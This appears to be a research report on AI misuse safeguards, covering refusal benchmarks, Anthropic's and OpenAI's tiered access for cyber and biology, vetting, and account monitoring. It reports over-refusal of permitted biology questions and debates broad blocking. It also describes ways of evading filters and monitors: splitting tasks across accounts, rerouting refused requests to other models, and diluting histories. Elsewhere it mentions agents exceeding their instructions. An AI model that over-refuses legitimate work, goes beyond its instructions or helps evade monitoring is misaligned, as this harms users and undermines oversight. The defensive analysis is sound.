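| Model | Restricted questions refused, first run | Restricted questions refused, 2 July | Permitted questions answered, first run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | not repeated | 76.3% |
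| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | not repeated | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | not repeated | 98–100% |

Most of the 52 models answered more than 98 per cent of the permitted questions, but a model can do this simply by refusing almost nothing. Only Claude models refused more than 90 per cent of the restricted questions, and those models also refused between about a tenth and a quarter of the permitted ones.

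A student using Claude Sonnet 4.6 would, however, have had fewer than a quarter of their biology questions refused, because the wrongly refused questions were concentrated in themes close to the boundary, which are far more common in the benchmark than in a biology course. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Explanations usually give less help than procedures, so the refused conceptual questions may be a good place to look for mistakes that a developer could correct safely.

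Gemini 3.1 Pro provides the best evidence that a stricter filter need not block more harmless questions. Within weeks, the share of restricted questions it refused rose by 28 percentage points, while the share of permitted questions it answered changed by no more than about two points. In that time, safeguards in Google's developer interface, rather than the model itself, went from producing none of the refusals to nearly all of them. Gemini still answered about a quarter of the restricted questions after the change. The first improvements may add little over-refusal because they involve the most obvious requests, and no model in the study refused more than 90 per cent of restricted questions with almost no over-refusal.

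GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, by contrast, became 15 and 12 points less likely to refuse restricted questions. Their scores on permitted questions barely changed, so on this test the looser behaviour gave harmless users almost no benefit.

A wider margin would not necessarily close the gaps in the strictest models. One theme, which the researchers keep anonymous for safety, accounted for 42 to 45 per cent of the restricted questions that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question in it. Adding the theme to the constitution would more likely help, since a wider margin would mostly catch additional harmless questions on subjects the constitution already covers.

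The benchmark uses single questions without jailbreaks and does not assess whether an answer would help anyone do harm. The main results do not include Fable 5. They count refusing middle-tier questions as correct because the tests simulate a general user. Refusing a virologist who asks the same question therefore does not count as a mistake, and the same is true under Anthropic's definition of a false positive.

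### The case for blocking broadly

Anthropic's main argument is that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. The company bases this partly on assessments that found the model could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. A broad filter also makes it less useful for skilled groups to disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research, because the filter blocks ordinary virology too.

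A second argument is that without the filter, users would not have had the model at all. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos." In thezvi's view, if Anthropic had been unwilling to accept a crude filter, it would have kept the model back, and users would have had Opus for all their requests instead of about 5 per cent. thezvi found the safeguards annoying and wants Anthropic to reduce that share to 1 per cent and then to 0.1 per cent, but accepts its decision to prioritise avoiding missed threats. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives much the same justification, that strong safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone.

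Fallback strengthens this case by making each mistake less harmful. A student whose question about mitochondria goes to Opus 4.8 still gets a good answer. This lowers *B* in the formula above, which justifies a wider margin.

These arguments are convincing for the launch, when even biologists were no worse off than the day before because they could still use Opus. They are less convincing for a filter that stays in place. Anthropic removed most of the unnecessary blocks in about two months, so by the autumn a crude classifier was no longer the good reason for broad blocking that it had been in June. The remaining blocks on research have to be justified separately, on the grounds that the research itself is too dangerous to support for users Anthropic has not vetted.

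### The case of those who bear the cost

Falling back to a weaker model hurts a working scientist much more than a student. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80 per cent of the time. Its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and found strong candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted. Molecular design is among the subjects that Fable still sends to a weaker model. Researchers outside Anthropic's access programmes therefore can't use the abilities behind the company's best evidence of Mythos 5's scientific value.

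Clinicians gained more from the August update, but medicine still overlaps with the blocked subjects. Treating a poisoning involves toxicology, and treating an unusual infection may raise questions about virology, so the filter may still block doctors when expert help would be most useful. On long tasks, an interruption can also set users back by more than the one answer it replaces.

Marshall and colleagues argue that developers should withhold only a very small, carefully defined part of biology and leave the vast majority open. They also found that strictness in one model does little when others are permissive, since a malicious user turned away by one company can ask another company's model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388.

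How much this weakens the case for broad blocking depends on how much more Fable can do than freely available models. Blocking introductory explanations on Fable protects nobody. If Fable can do scientific work that none of those models can, as Anthropic's tests suggest, blocking that work prevents some uplift until they catch up. As in cybersecurity, this supports a filter that focuses on what the most capable model adds, and that the developer loosens as the advantage disappears.

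Neither side can yet put numbers into the formula. *H* depends on how many capable people would attempt an attack and how much the model would help them, while *B* depends on how much research was prevented or slowed. Marshall and colleagues plan to study what over-refusal withholds from legitimate users and how this harms them. Developers could already help by publishing separate block rates for students, clinicians and researchers, since an average over all users is a poor guide to any of these groups. Verification programmes can exempt some researchers from the filter, but students and family doctors will usually have to use the general version, where the help they can get depends on the width of the margin.

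## How can one model be offered in several tiers?

Under a trusted access programme, the developer checks who a user is, which a classifier cannot do, and loosens some safeguards for the users it approves.

Anthropic offers one set of weights under two names, Fable and Mythos, with stricter filters around Fable. OpenAI also loosens filters for some users, and it trains separate versions of its models that refuse less, which it reserves for approved users.

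### Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing the world's most important software. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted for a general release. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* puts the first group at 50 to 60 large companies. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

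Everyone else had no access until June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and let the Glasswing partners move to Mythos 5 without the cyber filters. Anthropic believes the filters remove what makes the model attractive to criminals. It describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and says Fable 5 offers no such unique offensive ability.

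Anthropic suspended both models later in June and restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the US government approved. In August it widened access by building Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. Such a product lets customers benefit from the model's skill without letting them ask it for anything they like.

Mythos 5.1 followed in September, again only for US organisations. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced two routes to it, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. By the time Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, vetted organisations could apply for Mythos through either programme. Anthropic charges the same for Fable and Mythos, so customers need approval to use Mythos but don't pay more for it.

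The value of approved access depends on the work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2. The 0.7-point gap comes from tasks on which Fable's filters intervened. A penetration tester or a virologist would notice a much larger difference, because the filters cover most of their work.

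### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose two people are using Fable 5.2 in Anthropic's app. One asks for an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and the other asks for help designing a drug molecule. Fable answers neither request because both fall in blocked categories.

The app reruns each blocked request on a less capable model in the same conversation. Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity requests, while Opus 5 handles those about biology, chemistry and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

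The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still part of the conversation and can trigger the filter again. The classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including attached files, search results and stored notes about the user, so a document can cause a block even when the user has typed nothing unusual.

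Opus has its own filters, which may also block the request. The user can then reword the request or, for defensive security work, apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Requests that try to extract Fable's hidden reasoning get no fallback. People who use Fable through the API, the interface that lets other software call the model, get a fallback only if they have set one up. Otherwise the model returns a signal that it has stopped.

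Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. If a biology classifier blocks a request before any output, the user still pays for it. Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, because wrong blocks are more common in cybersecurity than in biology. Biologists are still charged when their harmless questions are blocked by mistake.

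Falling back to a second model works as a safeguard only while that model is safe to offer for the subject. A user whose request goes to Opus 4.8 gets roughly the help that Anthropic had already decided to make generally available.

### Loosening one filter at a time

Because the filters are separate from the model, Anthropic can remove one and leave the rest in place. In June it planned to give a small number of biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters on, while the Glasswing partners had the cyber filters lifted. The current programmes also approve security work and the life sciences separately, so a user approved for one still has the filters for the other. This limits the damage from a misused account to one subject.

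Within cybersecurity, there are now several settings. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers above the public one, all of which include Mythos models:

- **Defense Access** covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
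- **Red Team Access** covers authorised penetration testing and the development of exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but heavy demand has made reviews slower.
- **Specialized Access** covers tests of systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic limits it to organisations with up to 25 users and reviews every application with the US government.

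Every tier prohibits some requests, including those for mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, or election interference, and any request that states a malicious purpose. Anthropic warns that the filters will also sometimes block permitted work.

Because Fable and Mythos share one set of weights, training the model to refuse every request for an exploit would make Mythos refuse them too, and the split would be pointless. Fable's protection on dual-use work must therefore come largely from the classifiers rather than from refusal training. Training still covers plainly malicious requests. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests to write code or operate a computer about as often as Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 did.

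### OpenAI's more permissive models

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a scheme in which individuals who verified their identity would face fewer obstacles in security work. Researchers and teams who needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

In April, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-5.4 for this second group. GPT-5.4-Cyber refuses less and can analyse compiled programs, which defenders often must examine without the source code. OpenAI planned to extend the wider programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited number of vetted users (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). OpenAI also gave the model to US and British government testers.

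GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access with a published flaw. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write a working demonstration of an attack on the flaw, but offered help with detection and repair. A verified user got the demonstration, but not help running it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote the demonstration and also helped run it against a live system.

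At that point, OpenAI's filters for verified users still blocked stealing passwords, hiding from detection, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme, now part of a product line called Daybreak, into two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders had been complaining of high refusal rates across the leading models. Daybreak Blue removed the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to do certain specialised tasks better.

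The results in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) show why OpenAI thought a separate model necessary. The company measured how often each model completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
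| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the rate by half a percentage point, while changing to the specially trained model raised it by another 93 points. On these tasks, almost all the resistance came from the model's own weights. OpenAI chose requests that the ordinary model was likely to refuse, so the test does not measure how much Blue helps with routine defensive work, its main purpose.

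This arrangement gives the public model two layers of protection against advanced attacks, a trained refusal and a filter, whereas Fable depends more heavily on its filter. However, the developer must train and test a second model for each generation, and the variant may be worse at some tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. Sol also did better on one difficult test of exploit development under the standard step limit.

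GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is more capable as well as more permissive. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system and turned 948 of them into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gain must come from GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model OpenAI built it on. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's abilities as Critical under its safety framework, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

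Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of customers because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. The company intends to extend access to all Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the scope researchers set, which matters because a permissive agent can do damage by exceeding its instructions even when its user is honest.

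### What approval unlocks at OpenAI today

Under OpenAI's rules at the end of November, approval for Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation also has approval for Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval on top of Red. The same level of vetting therefore lifts fewer restrictions on newer models, as one would expect if OpenAI asks for more evidence of trust when more could go wrong.

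After a company is approved, an administrator still has to choose which users or projects may have reduced refusals. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each user then has to turn them on, because the setting is off by default. The company's ordinary work therefore still goes through the ordinary filters. Anthropic similarly advises organisations to give each team only the tier it needs, and to leave everyone else without one.

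Both companies restrict what customers can pass on. A security firm that connected an unlocked model to a public chatbot would in effect give it to everyone. OpenAI forbids any use of Daybreak for outside customers and runs a separate partner programme for such work. Anthropic allows an approved firm to do security work for clients after a second review, as long as the firm's own staff operate the model and the client receives only finished, reviewed results.

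### Access for biologists

The biology programmes are either newer than the cyber ones or described in less detail publicly, and they rely more on institutions. Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September. The program gives professionals a version of Mythos whose filters permit life sciences research and development, which Fable sends to Opus.

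OpenAI requires applicants for its trusted access in biology to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. It also checks that the proposed research fits the institution's mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for selected institutions that already have a contract with the company, and lists biosafety and security controls among the factors OpenAI considers.

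| | Anthropic: cyber | OpenAI: cyber | Anthropic: life sciences | OpenAI: biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What approval changes | Cyber filters, at three levels | Filters on general models; Red adds more permissive models | Life-science filters on Mythos | Restrictions on life-science work |
| Who can apply | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all | Individuals for Blue, organisations for both | Life-science professionals | Organisations and selected institutions |
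| Main evidence | Identity, description of work; proof of testing experience for higher tiers | Identity, intended use, security capabilities | Professional research need | Affiliation, research purpose, biosafety controls |
| What stays restricted | Destructive and malicious acts; biology | Unauthorised or malicious acts; other safeguards | Everything outside the life sciences, including cyber | Harmful biological activity |

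Developers rely on institutions because a university, for example, can supervise a scientist's experiments and control which materials enter the laboratory. A developer therefore learns more from a university's approval than from a passport. Developers have no equally good way to check someone who works alone.

### What vetting can establish

A passport and a live photograph can confirm an applicant's identity, but not what the applicant will do later or whether the owner of a target has agreed to a test. For higher tiers, Anthropic therefore asks for evidence of past work, such as professional certificates, credit for discovering published flaws, or a test report with the client's details removed. In-house teams also have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

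Such evidence makes it harder for an impostor to qualify, but a criminal group could still register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. That is close to the minimum for a small firm without accreditation, which would also need public information about its services and a recent reference or report. Meeting these requirements would take time and leave a trail, so the check probably deters casual criminals much more than a state.

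Stealing an approved account is probably easier than building a false identity. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. These small devices prove a user's identity at login and do not work on fake websites, which makes a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI lets organisations confirm that their own login systems offer similar protection, and it accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer has listed.

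Anthropic applies comparable rules. For Defense Access, software that calls the model must use keys (long passwords for programs) that expire within seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would on average work for another three and a half days, which is still enough time for many requests. From 15 December Anthropic will stop accepting these keys and will require login methods that resist phishing, as it already does for the two higher tiers. Those tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices, though Anthropic has to rely on the organisation's own assurances for much of this.

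The number of accounts matters as well. Suppose that each account has an invented 1 per cent chance per year of being taken over, and that the chances are independent. The probability that at least one of *n* accounts is taken over is

1 − 0.99^*n*

This is about 22 per cent with 25 users, 53 per cent with 75, and above 99.99 per cent with 1,000. Limiting seats therefore gives real protection, but whoever runs a programme with thousands of members has to assume that someone will get in and rely on noticing it quickly.

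There have also been reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. If they are accurate, even limiting access to hand-picked partners did not keep everyone else out.

### Watching approved users

Approved users can misuse a model, and so can a colleague or an AI agent using their account. With the filters loosened, the developer relies more on detecting misuse afterwards. Since June, Anthropic has by default kept all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who would normally have it deleted at once. The company says it needs these records to detect attacks spread over many requests, uses them only for safety, and logs each time a person views them.

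This conflicts with the needs of the customers that most want access. A bank testing its own defences does not want a record of its weaknesses on another company's computers. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain, or who use the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about who is using them and why.

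Anthropic's proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the records in storage that the customer controls and runs automated checks there. If a check flags something, the customer does any human review by default. This should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen account, because the customer has good reason to investigate. It is weaker against a dishonest customer, which would be reviewing itself.

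The system was still not generally available in November. Until it is, some Cyber Verification Program customers who already had an exemption from data retention can keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic may therefore have the least data to review from a few of its least restricted accounts. These customers are presumably among those it knows best, but the exemption removes a check that Anthropic otherwise treats as essential to the programme.

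OpenAI also advises customers to guard against the model itself by running permissive agents in isolated environments, without access to sensitive systems or the open internet, and having an automated reviewer examine risky actions before the agent takes them. These precautions are useful even when the user has been vetted, because the agent can still misunderstand its task.

### Who is left out

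In April, Helton (2026) complained in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Anthropic had hand-selected the companies with access to Mythos while its new filters interrupted his own work. He had asked Claude to look for interesting patterns in the settings of a common programming tool. The tiers made the general product worse for users like him without giving them anything in return.

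O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting GPT-6 Cyber gives large vendors a useful head start. But he objects that their products depend on open-source software, whose maintainers often have no security budget and cannot afford an expensive contract. If similar models become widely available before those maintainers have repaired their code, attackers can target the unrepaired code.

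Since April, OpenAI has argued against selecting defenders by hand. It said then that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed objective checks that it could increasingly automate. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this plan with Anthropic's approach. OpenAI also pointed to free security scanning for more than 1,000 open-source projects.

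Since then, OpenAI has narrowed access for individuals, while Anthropic has widened it. In August, OpenAI described both Daybreak tiers as open to approved individuals. By the end of November, individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had it as an exception. An independent researcher with Blue is therefore subject to the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and cannot use the cyber models. Anthropic, which began with a few dozen large companies, now lets individuals apply for a version of Mythos 5.2 on an ordinary paid plan. That version does not cover penetration testing or writing exploits, so neither company currently has a normal way for a lone researcher to get its least restricted model.

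Anthropic has also responded with money and tools. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Maintainers without access can also benefit if members report the flaws they find. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high-severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports. Mozilla has a security team to handle such reports, but a volunteer who receives dozens at once may need help with repairs more than access to a model that finds more flaws.

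Small organisations face a cost even when the rules allow them access. Proof of certification, controlled devices and background checks are routine for a large security firm but expensive for a company with five employees. Anthropic's separate requirements for small testing firms reduce this burden without removing it, and OpenAI has no comparable alternative for scientists without an institution.

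Foreign organisations depend on the US government as well as the developer for access. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations in September, it said it was working with the government to admit international partners as quickly as possible. The government still helps review every application for Specialized Access. A power company in another country that wants to use that tier to test its own grid must therefore go through a review involving a foreign government, and describe the work it cannot do with the lower tiers.

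## Why does every layer leak?

Developers do not expect their safeguards to stop every attempt at misuse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. A safeguard can meet that standard even if some attempts get through.

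### Four causes and their defences

A filter is usually a smaller model than the one it protects, because it has to check a lot of traffic with little compute. The larger model may therefore follow a disguised request that the filter misses. Exchange classifiers reduce this problem by reading each answer together with the request.

Trained refusals and filters can miss a dangerous project that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces across several conversations, accounts or models. To detect such a project, a developer has to keep records and compare them over time.

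Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. The UK government's AI Security Institute adds in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that publishing the weights makes it largely infeasible to repair weaknesses found later. The main defence is to leave the knowledge out of the model before release.

Finally, if one model refuses a request, the person can ask another with weaker safeguards. No developer can prevent this alone, but it can safeguard its own older models and warn other companies.

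### What evasion costs the attacker

Evading a filter tends to make a model's answers worse, probably because the model has to handle an unnatural form of question or answer while solving the problem. In the test by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science exam fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one evasion method and to 32.3 per cent with another.

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. The share of the model's advantage over guessing that survived each method was

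(49 − 25) / (74.2 − 25) ≈ 0.49

(32.3 − 25) / (74.2 − 25) ≈ 0.15

Errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose all five steps of a task must be right, and the model gets each one right as often as it answered the exam questions correctly. The chance of complete success would be about 22 per cent normally, 2.8 per cent under the milder method and 0.35 per cent under the more damaging one. Exam questions are only a rough substitute for the steps of a real project, and an expert could correct some of the errors, though a novice would find that much harder.

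Defenders worry about the gap between the two scores because it shows that evasion methods differ in how much of the model's advantage they preserve. One method preserved more than three times as much as the other. Two methods are too few to estimate the smallest possible loss, which matters more than the average loss because an attacker who has found several methods will use the best one.

The protection also weakens as models improve, because half of a strong model's advantage may exceed an older model's full advantage. A developer should therefore compare the degraded answer with what the attacker could get elsewhere.

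*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that asking for the pieces of a harmless task separately gave worse results than asking for the whole task directly.

### Watching accounts as well as requests

Monitoring over time works by combining pieces of evidence that are too weak to act on separately. In an invented example, one user in 100,000 is working on something dangerous, and a certain warning sign is twice as common in the requests of such users as in those of everyone else. If the signs are independent, each one doubles the odds, so after *n* signs the odds that the user is dangerous are about

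2^*n* / 100,000

After one sign the probability is about 0.002 per cent. After ten it is about 1 per cent, and after 17 it is about 57 per cent, which would easily justify an investigation. A system that checks each exchange and then discards it never counts more than one sign. If the 17 signs are spread evenly over four accounts that the developer has not linked, no account shows more than five, and the highest probability for any account is about 0.03 per cent.

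But real signs are not independent. A virologist who works on dangerous pathogens for good reasons may produce the same signs every day, and a longer record would only make the system more confident in its mistake. Monitoring can show that someone is pursuing a project, but the developer may still need to know who they are and why they are pursuing it.

The developer also has to decide which part of a user's history to examine. The simplest defence in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* inspects a fixed number of recent requests. This worked well when most of a user's requests were harmful, but a long run of ordinary requests can push the suspicious ones out of the set being inspected. A second defence keeps a list of the most suspicious requests from the user's whole history. If ten of a user's 400 requests were suspicious and evenly spread, the latest 30 would on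 average include fewer than one of them, while a list of 30 could hold all ten. In tests with histories of up to 400 requests and lists of up to 30, this defence still identified some harmful users among a large number of harmless requests. It depends on a classifier rating each piece of a harmful task as at least slightly suspicious.

Newer work tries to link accounts as well. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) considers a service with tens of thousands of users and an attacker who can create unlimited accounts, each with an AI agent doing a harmless-looking part of a cyberattack. A standard monitor checks one agent's activity at a time. It generally detects misuse within that activity well, but it has no access to what the other accounts are doing.

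An account may also represent more than one person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a reseller who used one account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anyone examining that account's history would have seen different people's work mixed together.

Most of this monitoring has to be automatic because there are far too many cases for staff to investigate each one in depth. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million accounts banned in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day. That figure covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it does not show how many people sought help with weapons. The Frontier Model Forum considers people better than automated systems at judging ambiguous cases for now, but notes that human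 review is slow and exposes users' private material to reviewers.

### Thirty days of records

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its Mythos and Fable models lets its monitoring systems compare stored conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations the company already stored. It affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company does not keep prompts and answers after processing them.

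By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, but they cannot alter the access log. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires keeping them. Anthropic also uses the records to find new jailbreaks and reduce false positives.

The company's investigations provide the best evidence for the rule. In one, a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude used a zero-retention service to hide their questions. In another, criminals spent about three weeks using a stolen key to a company's AI account to attack other organisations. A filter that checks each request separately is unlikely to detect that an account's behaviour has changed. Neither case involved misuse of Fable or Mythos, so they are evidence that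 the problem exists but not of how well the new rule addresses it.

Keeping records for thirty days is also a compromise. Stolen passwords and fast cyberattacks will usually leave enough evidence within a month, but biological research can take years. If a project produced one warning sign every ten days, the records would contain only about three at any time, unless a system had already flagged the earlier ones.

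### The privacy objection

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report from August in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

Many customers accepted the security argument but could not easily comply. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that banks, law firms and drug companies handle material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Their own reviewers are trained and cleared to read it, but Anthropic's are not. A company that lets another firm store its data may also have to notify all its customers and change its contracts with them.

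A week after the risk report, OpenAI offered these customers an alternative. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it agreed that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but said automated systems could look for them without giving its staff access to the content. The two companies therefore disagreed less about the need for monitoring than about who should hold the records.

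### Letting the customer keep the records

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, less than three months after its rule took effect. The records stay in storage the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities.

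When the systems find a pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which the customer's security team investigates. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that these alerts contain no prompts or answers, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations. Honest customers have their own reason to want the system, because the alerts can also reveal an AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

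This answers most of the privacy objection, but Anthropic gives up some benefits of the 30-day rule. Its investigators cannot read a flagged conversation to learn how a new kind of attack works, and the company does not use the data to train its classifiers. Dishonest customers also remain a weakness, because the platform that hid its users' requests behind zero retention would have been investigating itself.

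OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, handles dishonest customers differently. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and may share the content if it wants to appeal. OpenAI can therefore act when a customer does not, but it must do so without reading the content, so it may find false alarms harder to recognise. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice.

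Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached a public beta in late November, and support for Microsoft's cloud is still to come. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible customers to use Fable with zero retention for internal applications. The filters still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse.

### When a blocked user goes elsewhere

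Monitoring one company's service does not stop a user from moving to another's. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could help develop vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to the zero-retention platform, which served dozens of life scientists, some connected to military institutions. The platform's developers had built it to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

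Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the network that had disguised where the requests came from. The bans made the operation less convenient, but the operator was back within days. Because of the classifier, the operator later changed the platform to send the scientists' biology requests to more permissive models.

In a second case from the same month, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on two weaker models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models had given mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less uplift than a stronger model would have. Pushing a user towards a weaker model therefore reduces the harm somewhat, although this relies on Anthropic's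 own estimate of the harm its product did.

A refusal does less good if the user can turn to another model that is nearly as capable. Anthropic shared its findings about the platform with the other affected AI companies and with governments, which is the closest thing to monitoring across services. To give such warnings, investigators must be able to read enough of the conversations to work out what the users were doing. If a system keeps customers' content from a developer's staff, they will have less to share.

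## How well do the safeguards hold in tests and in use?

Evidence on how well safeguards work comes from deliberate attacks on finished products, studies of what ordinary users obtain, and investigations of real misuse. Much of the apparent conflict between the results comes from differences in what each test measured. More than 1,000 hours of paid attacks on Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, while British government testers found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and most novices in a biology study gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them.

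### Fable 5's launch tests

Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers for Fable 5's launch in June 2026. When no one tried to evade them and the system was set to block requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. An outside partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The partner found these safeguards more robust than those of any other model it had tested.

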